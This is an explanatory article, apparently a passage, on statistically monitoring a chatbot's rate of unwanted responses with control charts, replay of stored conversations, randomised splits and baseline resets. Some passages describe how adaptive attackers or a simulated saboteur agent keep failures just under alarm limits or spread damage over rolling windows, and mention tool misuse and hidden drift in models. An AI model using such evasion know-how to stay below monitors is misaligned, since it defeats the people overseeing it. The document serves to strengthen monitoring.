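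An increase that stays just below the limits is more worrying. With an expected count of 128, attackers could obtain 24 extra unwanted responses every week without making a CUSUM with a target ratio of 1.4 rise steadily. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) derives an upper bound on the extra failures that an adaptive attacker can cause before one kind of sequential alarm goes off. The bound grows with the square root of the monitoring period's length.

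Attacks often come from a small number of accounts, so plotting the number of unwanted responses beside the number of accounts that received them can reveal attacks. The company can also give known attack methods their own stratum. But a regression chart is a poor defence against people who adapt to it, because its expected rates come from past users, most of whom weren't trying to avoid detection.

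### A release in the same week as new traffic

Suppose the company releases a new model the same week a game studio becomes a customer. Role play doubles to 20 percent of the traffic, and its rate rises from 300 to 450. The count is 244, against an expected 184.

The new players' requests may be riskier, with a rate of 600 against 300 for everyone else. Or the new model may be 50 percent worse at role play for everybody. The data give only the product of the two effects:

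$$\frac{450}{300}=(\text{effect of the new model})\times(\text{effect of the new users})$$

A factor of 1.5 could come entirely from the new model, entirely from the new users, or from both, for example as $1.25\times1.2$. In a regression, the columns that mark the new model and the new users are identical, so no amount of data from later weeks can separate their coefficients.

If the company recorded which requests came from the studio, it can check the old customers separately. They should get about 60 unwanted role-play responses a week if the model is no worse and 90 if it is worse, which is a clear difference. This comparison works only if the new model affects both groups equally. A fault that appears only in the kind of game the studio makes would leave the old customers' rate unchanged, and the company would wrongly blame the new users.

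Releasing the new model to a random half of users for two weeks avoids the problem, because both halves have the same mix of traffic. If the new model gives unwanted responses 40 percent more often, its half will have about 179 of them and the other half about 128, a difference of 2.9 standard deviations. Replaying the same prompts through both models can also separate the effect of the new model from the effect of a change in traffic.

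Using the old model's baseline for a new one is risky even if the traffic doesn't change. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a monitor for a question-answering system that looks up documents, with a target miss rate of 10 percent. When a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate was 9.9 percent with calibration on fresh data and 16.4 percent with calibration on the old model's scores. The monitor still detected a harmful shift after the switch in 88 to 89 percent of runs, so the fresh calibration had not hidden the shift. But fresh data can't show whether the new model is worse than the old one.

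### Charts of the fitted relationship

Several of these failures affect individual regression coefficients long before they affect the total. Zhang, Bui and Apley developed the score-based chart, and Wu and Apley later devised their bootstrap limits for it. In the running example, the score for role play is its observed count minus its expected count.

The chart computes a moving average of each coefficient's score and combines the averages into a single number, Hotelling's $T^2$. This can reveal changes that cancel out in the total. Suppose the role-play rate rises by 20 percent and the rate for tool tasks falls by 30 percent. The first change adds six responses per 100,000 and the second removes six, so the total stays at 64 and an ordinary regression chart shows no change. The weekly counts for the two strata are 1.5 and 1.9 standard deviations from expectation, but in a moving average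 with a weight of 0.2 the deviations eventually grow to about 4.6 and 5.7 standard deviations.

One test of the score chart used data on 196,587 credit card customers, of whom 1.8 percent defaulted within nine months. The models were fitted to data from 2003 to 2005, and the control limits were set with data from 2006. Monitoring ran from January 2007 to August 2008, as the subprime mortgage crisis developed. The score chart signalled consistently from March 2007, while a chart of the classification error did so only from about January 2008.

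Charts of individual coefficients showed that the intercept, which measures the default rate after adjustment for customers' characteristics, had been drifting upward since mid-2006. They also showed that an older credit score had become less useful for predicting defaults. The drift in the intercept was visible only after multiplying the score vectors by the inverse of the information matrix, which separates the effects of correlated covariates.

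This is good evidence for charting the relationship, but the comparison favoured that approach because the competing chart reduced each predicted probability to a yes or no, which discards a lot of information. A regression chart doesn't do that. The clearest signal also came from the intercept, which is close to what a regression chart measures.

The $T^2$ chart can give false alarms when the traffic mix changes. A mix change leaves the average score at zero but can make the scores more variable, which raises $T^2$. If role play doubles, the standard deviation of its weekly count rises from 7.7 to 11. Limits set at three old standard deviations are then only 2.1 new ones from the average, so this component alone would give a false alarm about every 29 weeks. Zhang, Bui and Apley recommend also using charts of single coefficients, which are less sensitive to this problem. For counts, the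 standard deviations are easy to recompute from each week's expected values.

A simpler check, which needs no special chart, is to refit the regression to the last four weeks and compare each coefficient with its baseline value. With 720 unwanted role-play responses in a twelve-week baseline and 240 in the recent weeks, the ratio of the two rates has a standard error of about 7 percent. A change in the rate from 300 to 500 would be clear, but a change of less than about 15 percent would not stand out. Comparing the two halves of the baseline in the same way before monitoring starts is also worthwhile, because if the coefficients already differ there, the assumption of a stable link has failed.

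*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) extends the score chart to models trained with any loss function, but warns that the average score may then differ from zero even when nothing has changed. So a company that predicts risk with a neural network should estimate the chart's centre line from separate baseline data.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tries to identify the type of change. The method measures how unusual each new case is, for example by the size of its prediction error, and ranks it among past cases. It gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current inputs, so a moderate change in the mix doesn't look unusual. The evidence accumulates like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the ranks aren't random, which makes the alarm anytime-valid. A second monitor looks only at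 the inputs. If only this monitor reacts, the method adjusts its weights and continues. If the main monitor raises an alarm while the inputs look normal, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both react, the inputs have moved too far from the old data for reweighting to work.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Younger patients, who are well represented in the old data, cause no alarm. Much older patients cause an alarm that points to the inputs, and a new microbe that is severe in children causes one that points to the relationship. This is the most useful of the newer methods here because it adjusts for covariate shift and checks whether that adjustment is still possible. But if role-play requests became riskier while the recorded inputs stayed the same, the relationship would appear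 to have changed, just as it would with a fault. If a bad release coincided with new traffic, both monitors would react and the method might attribute the alarm to the traffic. Ranking single responses would also be uninformative when only 64 in 100,000 are unwanted, so the company would probably have to rank groups of them.

### Would a richer regression solve the problem?

A more detailed regression might have prevented most of these failures. For example, splitting role play into ordinary and high-risk requests would have prevented the false alarm in that category. The twelve-week baseline has enough data for this split. It contains about 216 unwanted responses to ordinary role-play requests and 504 to high-risk ones, so the relative standard errors of the two rates are about 7 and 4 percent.

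However, the baseline has enough data for at most 15 strata, because it contains 1,536 unwanted responses and each stratum needs about 100 to estimate its rate with a relative standard error of 10 percent. A regression that shares coefficients across strata, or one that pulls uncertain estimates toward the average, can handle more strata, but it relies on the assumption that failed with the image tool. No regression can adjust for a feature that nobody records or for traffic that has never occurred, or separate the effects of two changes that always occur together.

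A richer model can also over-adjust and hide the degradation itself, for example if its inputs include a summary of the whole conversation. Refitting the regression regularly has a similar effect. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, continual retraining considerably delayed the alarm after a small shift, and they describe monitoring and updating as competitors. Their retrained models had adapted to the new conditions, so fewer alarms were a good sign, but in a safety chart the regression is the standard of comparison, and retraining it makes the fault part of that standard.

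Suppose the company refits its baseline every week to the latest twelve weeks, and the system then gets 40 percent worse. Six weeks later, half of the baseline comes from degraded weeks, so the expected rate is 20 percent too high and the ratio of observed to expected has fallen from 1.40 to 1.17. A CUSUM with a target of 1.4 tends to rise only when that ratio is above 1.19, so if the chart hasn't raised an alarm by then, it probably never will.

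## Finding the cause of an alarm and deciding when to reset the baseline

In the week with easier traffic and a worse system, the regression predicts 92 unwanted responses and the grader finds 129, so the chart raises an alarm. That count is ordinary for this chatbot, which averages 128. The alarm comes from the expected count, which has fallen by 36, so someone has to check whether the traffic became that much safer.

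*A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) investigates an alarm of this kind at a hospital in Telford, England. The hospital's mortality ratio (observed deaths divided by expected deaths, times 100) had jumped from 105 to 130 in a year. Observed deaths had hardly changed, while expected deaths had stayed below average for ten months in a row. The patients were no younger than before and their stays were getting longer, so they probably weren't healthier. But the staff had been recording fewer secondary diagnoses per patient, which lowered the number of deaths the regression predicted. Mohammed and Stevens couldn't say how much of the jump this explained. They recommend that every investigation begin by plotting observed and expected events separately.

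A change to a chatbot's prompt classifier can produce the same misleading result. Suppose the system and the traffic are both normal, but the changed classifier labels half of the role play and a quarter of the tool tasks as general chat. The recorded shares are then 80, 5 and 15 percent, as in the week with easier traffic. The expected count is again 92, but the observed count is 128.

| Recorded stratum | Expected | Observed if the system is 40% worse | Observed if the classifier is at fault |
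|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 32 | 45 | 68 |
| Role play | 30 | 42 | 30 |
| Tool tasks | 30 | 42 | 30 |
| Total | 92 | 129 | 128 |

The real degradation and the faulty classifier produce practically equal totals but different patterns across strata. After a real degradation, each stratum is a little over two standard deviations above its expected value. With the faulty classifier, only general chat is above its expected value, by more than six standard deviations. Reading the 68 flagged "general chat" responses would show that 40 of them were role play or tool tasks.

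### The order of investigation

The Australian state of Queensland sends its hospitals risk-adjusted charts every month and recommends a fixed order for investigating alarms. A hospital first checks whether the data are correct, and then whether its patients differed in ways the regression ignores (Duckett, Coory and Sketcher-Baker, 2007, *Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals*). *Performance monitoring in Australia and England* gives the full order as data, case mix, structure, process of care and carers. Queensland Health's *Variable life adjusted display and other national patient safety indicators guideline* (2024) says the causes checked first are also the more likely ones. The first round of investigations did find many coding problems, which frustrated the doctors.

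The sequence is partly a defence against what *Performance monitoring in Australia and England* calls the "casemix fallacy", which is to blame the quality of care for everything the regression leaves unexplained. A company that investigates its own product has more reason to make the opposite mistake and put everything unexplained down to traffic. For the chatbot, a similar order would be:

1. Check the data and the grader. Re-score the reference set, check a sample of prompt labels by hand, and confirm that the sampling and exclusions are the same as before.
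2. Compare observed and expected counts by stratum, and also by day, customer and server.
3. Compare the date of the rise and the affected strata with a log of changes to the model, system prompt and tools.
4. Run the old and new systems on the same conversations.

Queensland Health gives hospitals 30 days to respond to the most serious alarms, which is too long for a chatbot. With a million responses a day, a degradation that adds 18.4 unwanted responses per 100,000 would produce about 5,500 in 30 days. Rolling back a suspicious update before the investigation ends is often reasonable, but the company should keep a working copy of the update because it will need it for the fourth step.

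The log has to cover more than model versions. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, complained about its quality for six weeks, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights never changed. On March 4 Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A caching bug followed, which engineers fixed on April 10, and from April 16 to 20 the system prompt contained an instruction to be less wordy. Each change affected different traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

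A fault can also lie outside the model and its settings. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that in August 2025 some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing between servers. The reported harm was to quality, not safety. But if misrouted requests had twice the usual rate of unwanted responses, the overall rate would have risen by 0.8 percent at first, which no chart would detect, and by 16 percent at the peak. Comparing rates by server would have found the cause much sooner than comparing them by prompt type.

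### Splitting the change into mix and rates

Once the data check out, the company can calculate how much of a change in the total rate comes from the traffic mix. Let $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the share and rate of stratum $i$ in the baseline, and $p_i'$ and $\lambda_i'$ the new values. The change in the total rate is then

$$\Delta R=\underbrace{\sum_i (p_i'-p_i)\,\lambda_i}_{\text{mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_i p_i\,(\lambda_i'-\lambda_i)}_{\text{rates}}+\underbrace{\sum_i (p_i'-p_i)(\lambda_i'-\lambda_i)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

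For the week with easier traffic and a worse system, in unwanted responses per 100,000, this gives:

| Stratum | Mix | Rates | Interaction | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | +2.0 | +5.6 | +0.8 | +8.4 |
| Role play | −15.0 | +12.0 | −6.0 | −9.0 |
| Tool tasks | −5.0 | +8.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | −18.0 | +25.6 | −7.2 | +0.4 |

The total rate rose by only 0.4 because two large changes almost cancelled out. The interaction is negative because traffic moved away from role play and tool tasks, where the fault adds the most unwanted responses. The interaction belongs to neither cause alone, so the company has to decide where to count it.

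A regression chart counts the interaction, −7.2, as part of the rate effect. Observed minus expected is 64.4 − 46 = 18.4, which equals 25.6 − 7.2. This is what the fault added to the week's actual traffic. The fault would add 25.6 at the usual mix, so 25.6 is the better guide to next month if the easy traffic came from a school holiday. A third option, which demographers take from a 1955 paper by Kitagawa, assigns half of the interaction to each effect, making the mix effect −21.6 and the rate effect 22.0. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) notes that this rate effect equals the difference between two standardised rates that both use the average of the two populations' structures.

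The disagreement disappears on a ratio scale if the fault is proportional, because the change in mix multiplies the total by 0.72 and the fault multiplies it by 1.40, in either order. If the fault affects only role play, the ratio also depends on the mix, so a report should state which mix it used.

The individual entries in the mix column are easy to misread. General chat's entry is +2.0, even though moving traffic to general chat lowers the total. Subtracting the baseline total of 64 from each $\lambda_i$ in the mix term fixes this without changing the column's sum. The entries become −4.4 for general chat, −11.8 for role play and −1.8 for tool tasks.

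No such formula can detect a hidden change within a stratum, which appears in the rates column. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example from classification. A measure of accuracy for one class falls from 0.80 to 0.77 because of the other classes in the data. The relationship between inputs and labels has not changed, but the decomposition attributes the entire fall to a change in that relationship.

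Traffic that appears in only one of the two periods needs a separate entry. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk* (2026) first measures how much new loan products change the overall result, then compares mix and performance only on products present in both periods. In the previous section's example, the booking tool moved a tenth of the traffic from general chat to bookings, which had a rate of 250 per 100,000, and the overall rate rose from 64 to 87. The bookings account for 18.1 of the 23 extra responses per 100,000, and the changed mix of the other three strata accounts for 4.9. Under the credit framework, the 18.1 would be classed as business expansion, not direct evidence that the model got worse. For a safety metric, "unknown" is a better label, since nobody has measured how the old system would have handled bookings.

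### Replaying the same conversations

Replay avoids the strata altogether. The company takes stored conversations, removes the last response, and has both the old and the new system write a new one. The same grader then judges all the responses, in mixed order and without knowing which system wrote which. Using conversations from the baseline period as well as the current one makes a table of four rates:

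| | Baseline conversations | Current conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 64 | 46 |
| New system | 89.6 | 64.4 |

Moving down a column changes only the system, and moving along a row changes only the traffic. If role-play requests had become riskier in an unrecorded way, the regression would still predict 64 for the current week, but the old system would have a higher rate on the current conversations, equal to the new system's.

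Using the same conversations for both systems also makes the comparison more precise. With 200,000 current conversations, the old system gives about 92 unwanted responses and the new one 129. If the two results were independent, the difference of 37 would be 2.5 standard deviations. But some conversations are likely to cause unwanted responses from both systems. If 60 do, the systems differ on 101 conversations (only the old one fails on 32, and only the new one fails on 69), and the difference of 37 is 3.7 standard deviations.

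OpenAI uses replay mainly to forecast how a new model will behave after release. With replay, Williams and colleagues correctly forecast the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content between releases, compared with 7 using the challenging prompts described earlier. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They were more accurate than that assumption mainly for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

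Williams and colleagues then separated two sources of error. Write $r(X\to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ answers conversations from the deployment of model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for $X$'s actual rate in production. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was $r(5.4\to5.2)$. After release, they also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which gives

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.2)}$$

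The model and the conversations are the same in the first factor on the right, so any difference comes from the replay environment, such as a search tool that works differently there. Only the conversations differ in the second factor. The two errors can partly cancel.

The environment accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, because the conversations were different. The worst actual forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. That forecast was for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool described earlier. The replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that their sampling pipeline differed from the one used in production,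 a problem they have since fixed.

These errors are a reason to compare one replay with another, rather than with production, when investigating an alarm. A 40 percent degradation is a factor of 1.4, which is smaller than the median forecasting error. If both systems run in the same environment, much of the environment's error cancels. It doesn't cancel when the environment prevents the behaviour. For example, neither system can misuse a browser tool that the replay doesn't reproduce. So the company should first replay the current system on that system's current conversations. If the result is far from the production rate of 64.4, the environment is not good enough for this metric.

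### Simulated tools and other limits of replay

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. Giving the simulator access to the original session, the code at that point, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only network services raised this to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

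This is impressive but doesn't prove that the two environments produce the same rate of misbehaviour. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a better one might have noticed more. Rates of misaligned behaviour were similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, which is more direct evidence. But the sessions came only from traffic for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, and the original session is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a very different path, as a badly degraded model might.

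Replay also covers only one response. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary tests, but a stored conversation can't show how the user would have reacted to a different answer. Replay therefore mostly misses harms that build up over a long conversation. Before a release, it also can't include uses the release will attract or requests that make sense only with a new tool. This matters less after an alarm, because the new conversations already exist, but an old system without the tool still can't answer those requests properly. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

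### Testing for small changes in disposition

Two runs of the same model on the same prompts give different counts, so an investigator needs to know how large a difference can arise by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) shows how to measure this. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. The self-interest test has 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs. A second model classifies the answers.

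To create drift of known strength, Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan always compared the result with the same model trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can weaken refusals. In a *null test*, every version answered all the questions twice. The two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged 0.6 points over the 40 versions. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

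The main result is for Qwen, which can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75 percent harmful answers gave only 1.2 points fewer acceptable answers than the version trained on correct ones. Kaplan reports such results with a bound on what the test could have missed, here 2.9 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the same version gave 30 points fewer. Reasoning for 256 tokens, or a few sentences, hid about four fifths of the drift. At 100 percent harmful answers, the drift was 12 points with reasoning on and 43 with it off.

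The log of changes should therefore include the reasoning setting, and a replay should use both settings. A cut in reasoning effort, like the one in Claude Code, might expose a change that earlier training had already made. Kaplan also found differences of up to 3 points between servers running the same model, about as large as the smallest drift the test could detect with reasoning on, so both systems should run on the same server.

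The test is much too coarse to confirm the chatbot's alarm directly. Three percentage points are 3,000 responses per 100,000, while the alarm concerns a rise of 18 per 100,000. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same formula, distinguishing 64 from 89.6 per 100,000 takes about 184,000. The questions work because they provoke the behaviour far more often than ordinary traffic does, so a shift in the answers suggests that the model has changed but doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in production.

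Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel if they are the same for both versions. This seems right for a frozen grader with constant error rates, but Fiedler's results with exam answers suggest that error rates can depend on the model being graded. Two judge models also rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for looking like tests, although the most test-like questions didn't drift less than the others. Replayed conversations look much less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1 percent of replays, 5.4 percent of real traffic and nearly all of the traditional tests as evaluations. Finally, Kaplan studied deliberate training on harmful data, so how well the method detects ordinary product updates is unknown.

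### Randomised traffic splits

A randomised split assigns users to the old or new system by chance. Both groups use real tools, continue their conversations and react to what they read, so a split covers most of what replay misses. It also removes one of the chart's worst problems, which is variation that affects all users. For example, a news event that makes everyone's requests darker raises the rate in both groups but barely changes the difference between them. When this shared variation is large, a split can detect a degradation that no chart of weekly totals could. With 100,000 graded responses per group each week, it has a 90 percent chance of detecting the 40 percent degradation after about two and a half weeks.

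Randomization should be by user rather than by request. If a user's requests alternate between systems, each system continues conversations that the other has influenced, and the comparison again loses the later turns. With randomization by user, the analysis must allow for the similarity among responses from the same user's conversations.

Replay and a split can give different results because they measure different effects. For example, the update that made the model more willing to write violent scenes raised the role-play rate from 300 to 360 and doubled role play's share of the traffic.

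| Comparison | Old system | New system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of baseline conversations | 64 | 70 | 6 |
| Replay of current conversations | 92 | 104 | 12 |
| Split, if existing users write more role play | 64 | 104 | 40 |
| Split, if newcomers bring the role play | 92 | 104 | 12 |

In the third row, only users with the new model change their habits, so the split correctly attributes the whole increase to the update. The company should compare the groups' total rates here, because adjusting for the mix would remove most of the effect. In the last row, people sign up because they have heard about the new model, but the split randomly assigns half of them to the old one. Role play increases in both groups, so comparing them misses that part of the effect.

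A split exposes people to a system that may be worse, so for a severe harm, replay should come first, and a split makes sense only if replay finds nothing alarming. The easiest way to run a split is to keep a small group on the old system, as suggested earlier, because the comparison is then already running when an alarm occurs.

### When to reset the baseline

After an explained change, the old expected counts may no longer be the right standard. The proper response depends on the cause.

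| Cause | What to do with the baseline |
|---|---|
| The grader or prompt classifier changed | Re-score the stored baseline responses and refit |
| A new kind of request within the existing product | Keep the old rates and add a stratum |
| A fault that engineers have repaired | Keep the baseline and leave the faulty weeks out of any later fit |
| A change to the system that the company accepts | Start a new baseline, but keep charting against the old one |
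| Nobody has found the cause | Keep the baseline |

For a new kind of request, the company should estimate the new stratum's rate by replaying the requests on the old system, so that a degradation doesn't become part of the standard. A replay is impossible with a new tool, so the company then needs the randomised trial described earlier.

Accepted changes need the most care because small ones add up. If each of six releases is 10 percent worse than the last and the company starts a new baseline every time, no chart shows a change of more than 10 percent, but the sixth release is 77 percent worse than the original. To prevent this, the company should multiply the release-to-release ratios together and set a limit on the cumulative ratio in advance. Someone outside the team that made the release should approve each reset.

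Restarting a CUSUM after an alarm is different from resetting the baseline. Duckett and colleagues explain that in Queensland the control limits restart after each alarm, so the chart can raise another if the bad run continues. The expected risks do not change. Queensland Health can also exempt a hospital from reviewing an indicator's most serious alarms for 12 months if the cause is solely structural or resource-related. A similar exemption would be risky for a chatbot, because people could blame the first fault for alarms caused by a second.

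### Fixed and rolling baselines

A company could use a rolling baseline, which always consists of the most recent weeks, instead of deciding case by case when to reset it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared rolling and fixed baselines in a simulation. Five language-model agents answered 50 questions from their own memories and learned from one another. The right answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so well-functioning agents had to change too. Helm and colleagues charted a single number that summarized the state of the whole group at each step.

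The chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned when its baseline was fixed on steps 100 to 300, but it mostly stayed within its limits with a rolling baseline of the last 200 steps. Helm and colleagues then turned one agent into a saboteur that replied with a meaningless phrase at a rate that rose to 75 percent. The rolling chart raised several alarms when the rate reached 75 percent within ten steps. When the increase took 800 steps, the limits shifted along with the damage and the chart stayed mostly quiet, although the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level than after the sudden attack.

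Suppose the charted value jumps and stays at its new level. Once the rolling baseline's whole window lies after the jump, the baseline has moved by the same amount as the value, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false alarm rate. A CUSUM with a rolling reference has the same weakness, except that it keeps any evidence it gathered while the jump was entering the window. An attacker can therefore spread a given amount of damage over many windows, making the shift within each one as small as necessary. Helm and colleagues prove this under conditions that include independent, stable data when nothing is wrong, which they admit doesn't hold even in their simulation. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow attack.

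A chatbot needs no saboteur for this. Suppose the traffic mix is constant and the rate of unwanted responses rises by 2 percent a week. An eight-week rolling baseline is the average of the previous eight weeks, so the ratio of the current rate to the baseline settles at

$$\frac{8}{1.02^{-1}+1.02^{-2}+\dots+1.02^{-8}}=1.09$$

| Week | Rate per 100,000 | Rolling baseline | Ratio to rolling baseline | Ratio to fixed baseline |
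|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 83 | 76 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| 26 | 107 | 98 | 1.09 | 1.67 |
| 52 | 179 | 164 | 1.09 | 2.80 |

After a year the rate has nearly tripled, but the gap is still 9 percent. A CUSUM with a target ratio of 1.4 starts to climb only when the gap reaches 19 percent, so it would hardly ever signal. With 200,000 graded responses a week and only chance variation, single-week limits would give two or three alarms during the year, and each would look like an isolated bad week. With a fixed baseline, the single-week limit would typically raise an alarm after about nine weeks, when the rate had risen by a fifth.

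A longer window helps only modestly. For slow growth of $g$ per week and a window of $w$ weeks, the gap is roughly $g(w+1)/2$, so a twelve-week window increases it to just 13 percent.

Queensland's charts use a rolling baseline, with a regression that covers the latest 12 months. In 2007 the charts went to 87 hospitals, and one hospital's decline hardly affects an average over that many. A decline across the whole state would be harder to see because it would shift the baseline too, and a company with a single chatbot has the same problem.

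The fixed baseline that failed in the simulation had no covariates. A regression chart can keep its rates fixed and still adjust for changes in traffic, but this avoids the conflict only for legitimate changes that appear in the covariates. It seems sensible to judge whether the system is acceptable against the fixed baseline alone, and to use a rolling baseline alongside it to find when a sudden change began.

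### What an outside reviewer would need

"Explained by traffic" is a convenient verdict for a company, since it requires no repair. An outside reviewer, such as a regulator or an auditor, can judge it only from a record that includes the following:

- the metric's definition, the grader's version, the covariates, the baseline weeks and the alarm rule, all with dates that show the company fixed them before the alarm
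- observed and expected counts for each stratum, and the split into mix, rates and interaction
- the results of re-scoring the reference set and of checking the prompt labels by hand
- the complete log of changes, including servers and reasoning settings
- the four replay rates, and how closely a replay of the current system matched production
- every analysis that the team tried, including those that pointed to degradation
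- any change to the baseline, who approved it, and the cumulative ratio to the original

The replay results also need a bound like Kaplan's on what the test could have missed. If the old and new systems each produce 92 unwanted responses in 200,000 replays, the new system could still be worse. Without the benefit of pairing, a test of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a degradation only if it is about 40 percent or more, which is the size of the fault in the running example. Ten times as many replays would lower that threshold to about 13 percent.

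In Queensland, a hospital responding to a serious alarm must describe the cases it reviewed, the problems it found and its plan of action. A committee in the state health department then decides whether the response is adequate, and can ask for more. Most AI companies have no body with that power over their monitoring, but they could at least publish their corrections.

Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and a revised set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. Afterwards they found two errors. One had weakened the rival forecasts from challenging prompts. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made replay look better than it was. The paper reports the results at all three stages. Replay beat the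 challenging prompts on eight of nine behaviours before the corrections and on six of nine after them.
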